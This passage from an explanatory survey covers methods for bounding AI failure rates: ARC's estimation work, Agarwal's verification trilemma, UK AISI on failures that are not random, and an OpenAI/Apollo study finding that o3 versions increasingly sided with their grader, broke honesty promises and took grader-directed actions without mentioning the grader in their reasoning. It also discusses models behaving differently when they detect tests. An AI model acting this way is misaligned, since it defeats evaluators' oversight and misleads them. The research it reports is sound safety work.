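ARC also shows how its simplest approach, which models a network one layer at a time, can fail. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks that the two results match. The results always match, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first layer got its result treats them as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match.

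Accurate estimates are infeasible in general because the problem is at least NP-hard. ARC hopes that estimates can still be good enough if they use information about how training produced the network.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights, where there is no training to account for. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks averages, correlations and more detailed statistics from layer to layer without running any inputs. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Sampling with the same computation does worse than always guessing zero. The method has good guarantees only for wide random networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling at eight hidden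 layers.

Any such estimate also needs a formal definition of the failure. ARC assumes a catastrophe detector, another program that examines the model's output, but says it does not know how to build one with the required properties. The estimate leaves out any catastrophe the detector cannot recognize.

### The trilemma of soundness, completeness and tractability

Heuristic estimates don't provide certainty, and Agarwal argues that any procedure that does must have some other limitation. A verification procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal's trilemma states that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means correct behavior over an unlimited set of inputs.

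Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is above a cutoff. The system counts as aligned if its cutoff is at most 0.05. Two systems with cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to inputs between those values, but only the first is aligned. If a verifier tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems answer yes every time. A sound verifier cannot certify the second system, so it must reject the first as well.

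Any $n$ tests leave a gap of at least $1/(n+1)$ between 0 and 1. If the limit for alignment lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier has to reject every aligned system whose cutoff is in the lower half. That half covers at least $1/(2(n+1))$ of the possible cutoffs, which is 5 percent for nine tests and 0.05 percent for 999.

The example is less troubling than it looks, because the verifier knows that the limit is 0.05 and can test that number. A yes proves that the cutoff is below 0.05, and the only aligned system this test rejects is one whose cutoff is exactly 0.05. A verifier that could read the system's code would look up the cutoff. Agarwal's proof that sound and tractable procedures must be incomplete applies only to verifiers that learn about a system by running it on particular inputs. Proof checkers, and software that bounds a network's output over a whole region of inputs,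 can cover infinitely many inputs without running each one.

The other half of the trilemma, that sound and complete procedures cannot be tractable, does apply to verifiers that read the code. It restates two known results. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method works for every such network unless P equals NP. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so they fall under the NP-completeness result instead of Rice's theorem.

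The limits on certifying an infinite domain from a finite sample were also known. Agarwal acknowledges all this and says the new parts are the combined framework, an argument that its two halves are independent, and the calculation of the gap.

A posteriori bounds avoid the trilemma because a test that uses them is allowed to reject good answers. Suppose an engineer will accept an energy error of up to 0.1 in the stretched string, and the approximation's true error is 0.0401. The engineer would reject it using the simplest residual bound, which was 0.140, but accept it using the Prager–Synge bound of 0.0413. Neither bound can lead the engineer to accept an error above 0.1, because neither is ever smaller than the true error.

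More computation often tightens loose bounds. Suppose part of a network computes $x - x$, which is always zero, for $x$ between 0 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately shows only that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot certify that the result stays below 0.6. Splitting the range of $x$ in half and bounding the terms on each half narrows the limits to −0.5 and 0.5, which proves that the result stays below 0.6.

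Agarwal tried a bound of this kind on a network with 32 hidden units that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The bound certified smaller squares covering up to 49 percent of the area and was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. Some of the larger squares may have been impossible to certify because the network output less than 0.5 in places, as it was only 95 percent accurate on a grid of test points.

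The trilemma rules out a fast procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible system. It doesn't limit how many of the systems people build could pass a sound test, and developers can choose designs that are easier to verify.

### When failures are not random

The learning-theory guarantees for debate allow failures on a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and UK AISI was concerned that an advanced model might control which inputs it fails on. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percent, and a mistake would be catastrophic in 100 out of a million uses. If failures occur at random, the expected number among those 100 uses is at most 0.1. But a system that fails on exactly those 100 still meets the guarantee, because its overall failure rate is only 0.01 percent.

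UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that nothing depends on a single response, but does not consider this a complete solution when one dishonest answer could cause serious harm. Averaging also does little when a system gives the same wrong answer every time.

A system that behaves differently when it detects a test also makes test results less informative about real use. Suppose every real use looks real to the system, but only one test in 1,000 does. Inputs that look real are then 1,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, so the factor of 50 becomes 1,000. The bound from 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, because only about three of those tests provided any evidence about real use.

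Low-probability estimation could help here. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists it as a research priority because systems that intend to subvert supervision may cause harm only in very rare cases, which small benchmarks cannot measure. ARC argues that a deceptive system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would have a higher probability of acting harmfully during tests than a benign system, even if nobody observed it. An estimate would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two systems. ARC acknowledges that the approach fails if the testers' distribution leaves out the inputs on which the system would cause harm.

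### Models that learn to please their grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, these two policies produce the same outputs, so good test scores, however many, give no evidence about which one the model learned.

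In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

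A model that follows the leadership would break the promise more often in the second case. A model that ignores both preferences would behave the same way in each. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
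|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader, the late one much more strongly. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style preferences, such as the type of quotation mark, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run, by amounts that varied between evaluations. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

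These were intermediate versions of one model without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that people used. In the early version, both sets of documents also lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, possibly as a side effect. The researchers attribute this to the documents drawing attention to honesty in general. The comparison within each pair is still informative, because the two copies differed only in the documents they were given.

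The method resembles a consistency check. A large difference shows that beliefs about the grader affect the model's behavior, but a difference of zero does not show that the model is aligned. The documents might have failed to change its beliefs, or those beliefs might affect its behavior only in situations the test left out.

The researchers also looked for explicit reasoning about graders in evaluations designed to reveal it. Two versions of o3 wrote such reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of cases, the model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

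### A developer's case that the risk is low

Developers already have to judge systems that may respond to tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of the summer of 2026. The argument is a chain of qualitative claims, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four separate lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the details of these models' training, and tests of their alignment.

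The four lines add less to each other if they could fail together. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a serious problem, the chance that all four missed it would be 0.01 percent. If they all relied on tests that the models recognized, that chance could be as high as 10 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

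Anthropic also claims in its report that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument from limited capability has an advantage over the others, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it is trying to do. But the argument stops holding as models become more capable, and it requires capability tests that a model cannot deliberately fail.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluation group. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the access to information that Anthropic described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Reviewers working under these conditions can find gaps in an argument, but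 they cannot repeat the measurements behind it to check them.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing. METR also says it made minor changes in response to feedback but did not change any of its conclusions.

Anthropic has measured many quantities but has no known constant that converts them into a bound on the harm. These measurements are error indicators, so reassuring values do not rule out large harm.

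### Optimizing against a bound and against an indicator

Let $e(v)$ be the error of an approximation $v$, and let $\eta(v)$ be an upper bound that is valid for every $v$ in some class:

$$e(v) \le \eta(v) \quad \text{for all } v.$$

As with the Astral loss, the inequality holds for every $v$ in the class, so neither an optimizer searching for the smallest $\eta(v)$ nor an adversary can find a $v$ that violates it.

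An error indicator may be wrong in some cases, and optimization tends to find them. Suppose a failure requires two conditions, and a developer estimates its rate by assuming they are independent. At first they are, and each occurs on 1 percent of inputs, so the estimated and true failure rates are both 0.01 percent. Training to reduce the estimate then lowers each condition's rate to 0.5 percent but makes the two always occur together. The estimate falls to 0.0025 percent while the true rate rises to 0.5 percent, 50 times what it was. Wu and Hilton hope to use such estimates in training, so they would need some defense against this outcome. The error-regret results for learned rewards describe the same danger, since a policy can exploit a few large errors even when the average error is small.

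The statistical limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests is valid for a system that the developer chose before testing. Suppose a developer instead tests 100 systems, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and releases one that passes every test. Each system has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is over 99 percent. To keep the same confidence whichever system they release, the developer needs about 7,600 clean tests instead of 3,000.

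That correction requires counting the candidates, and a training process that learns from the test results effectively compares far too many. Fresh tests on the finished system solve this problem if the system behaves the same way in them as in ordinary use. If it might behave differently, the developer needs a bound whose proof does not depend on why the system behaves as it does. The duality gap and machine-checked proofs provide such bounds, but they guarantee only the property in their specification. Højmark and colleagues' comparison does not, because if developers trained models to show no difference between the two copies, a small difference would become much weaker evidence that the models ignore their grader.
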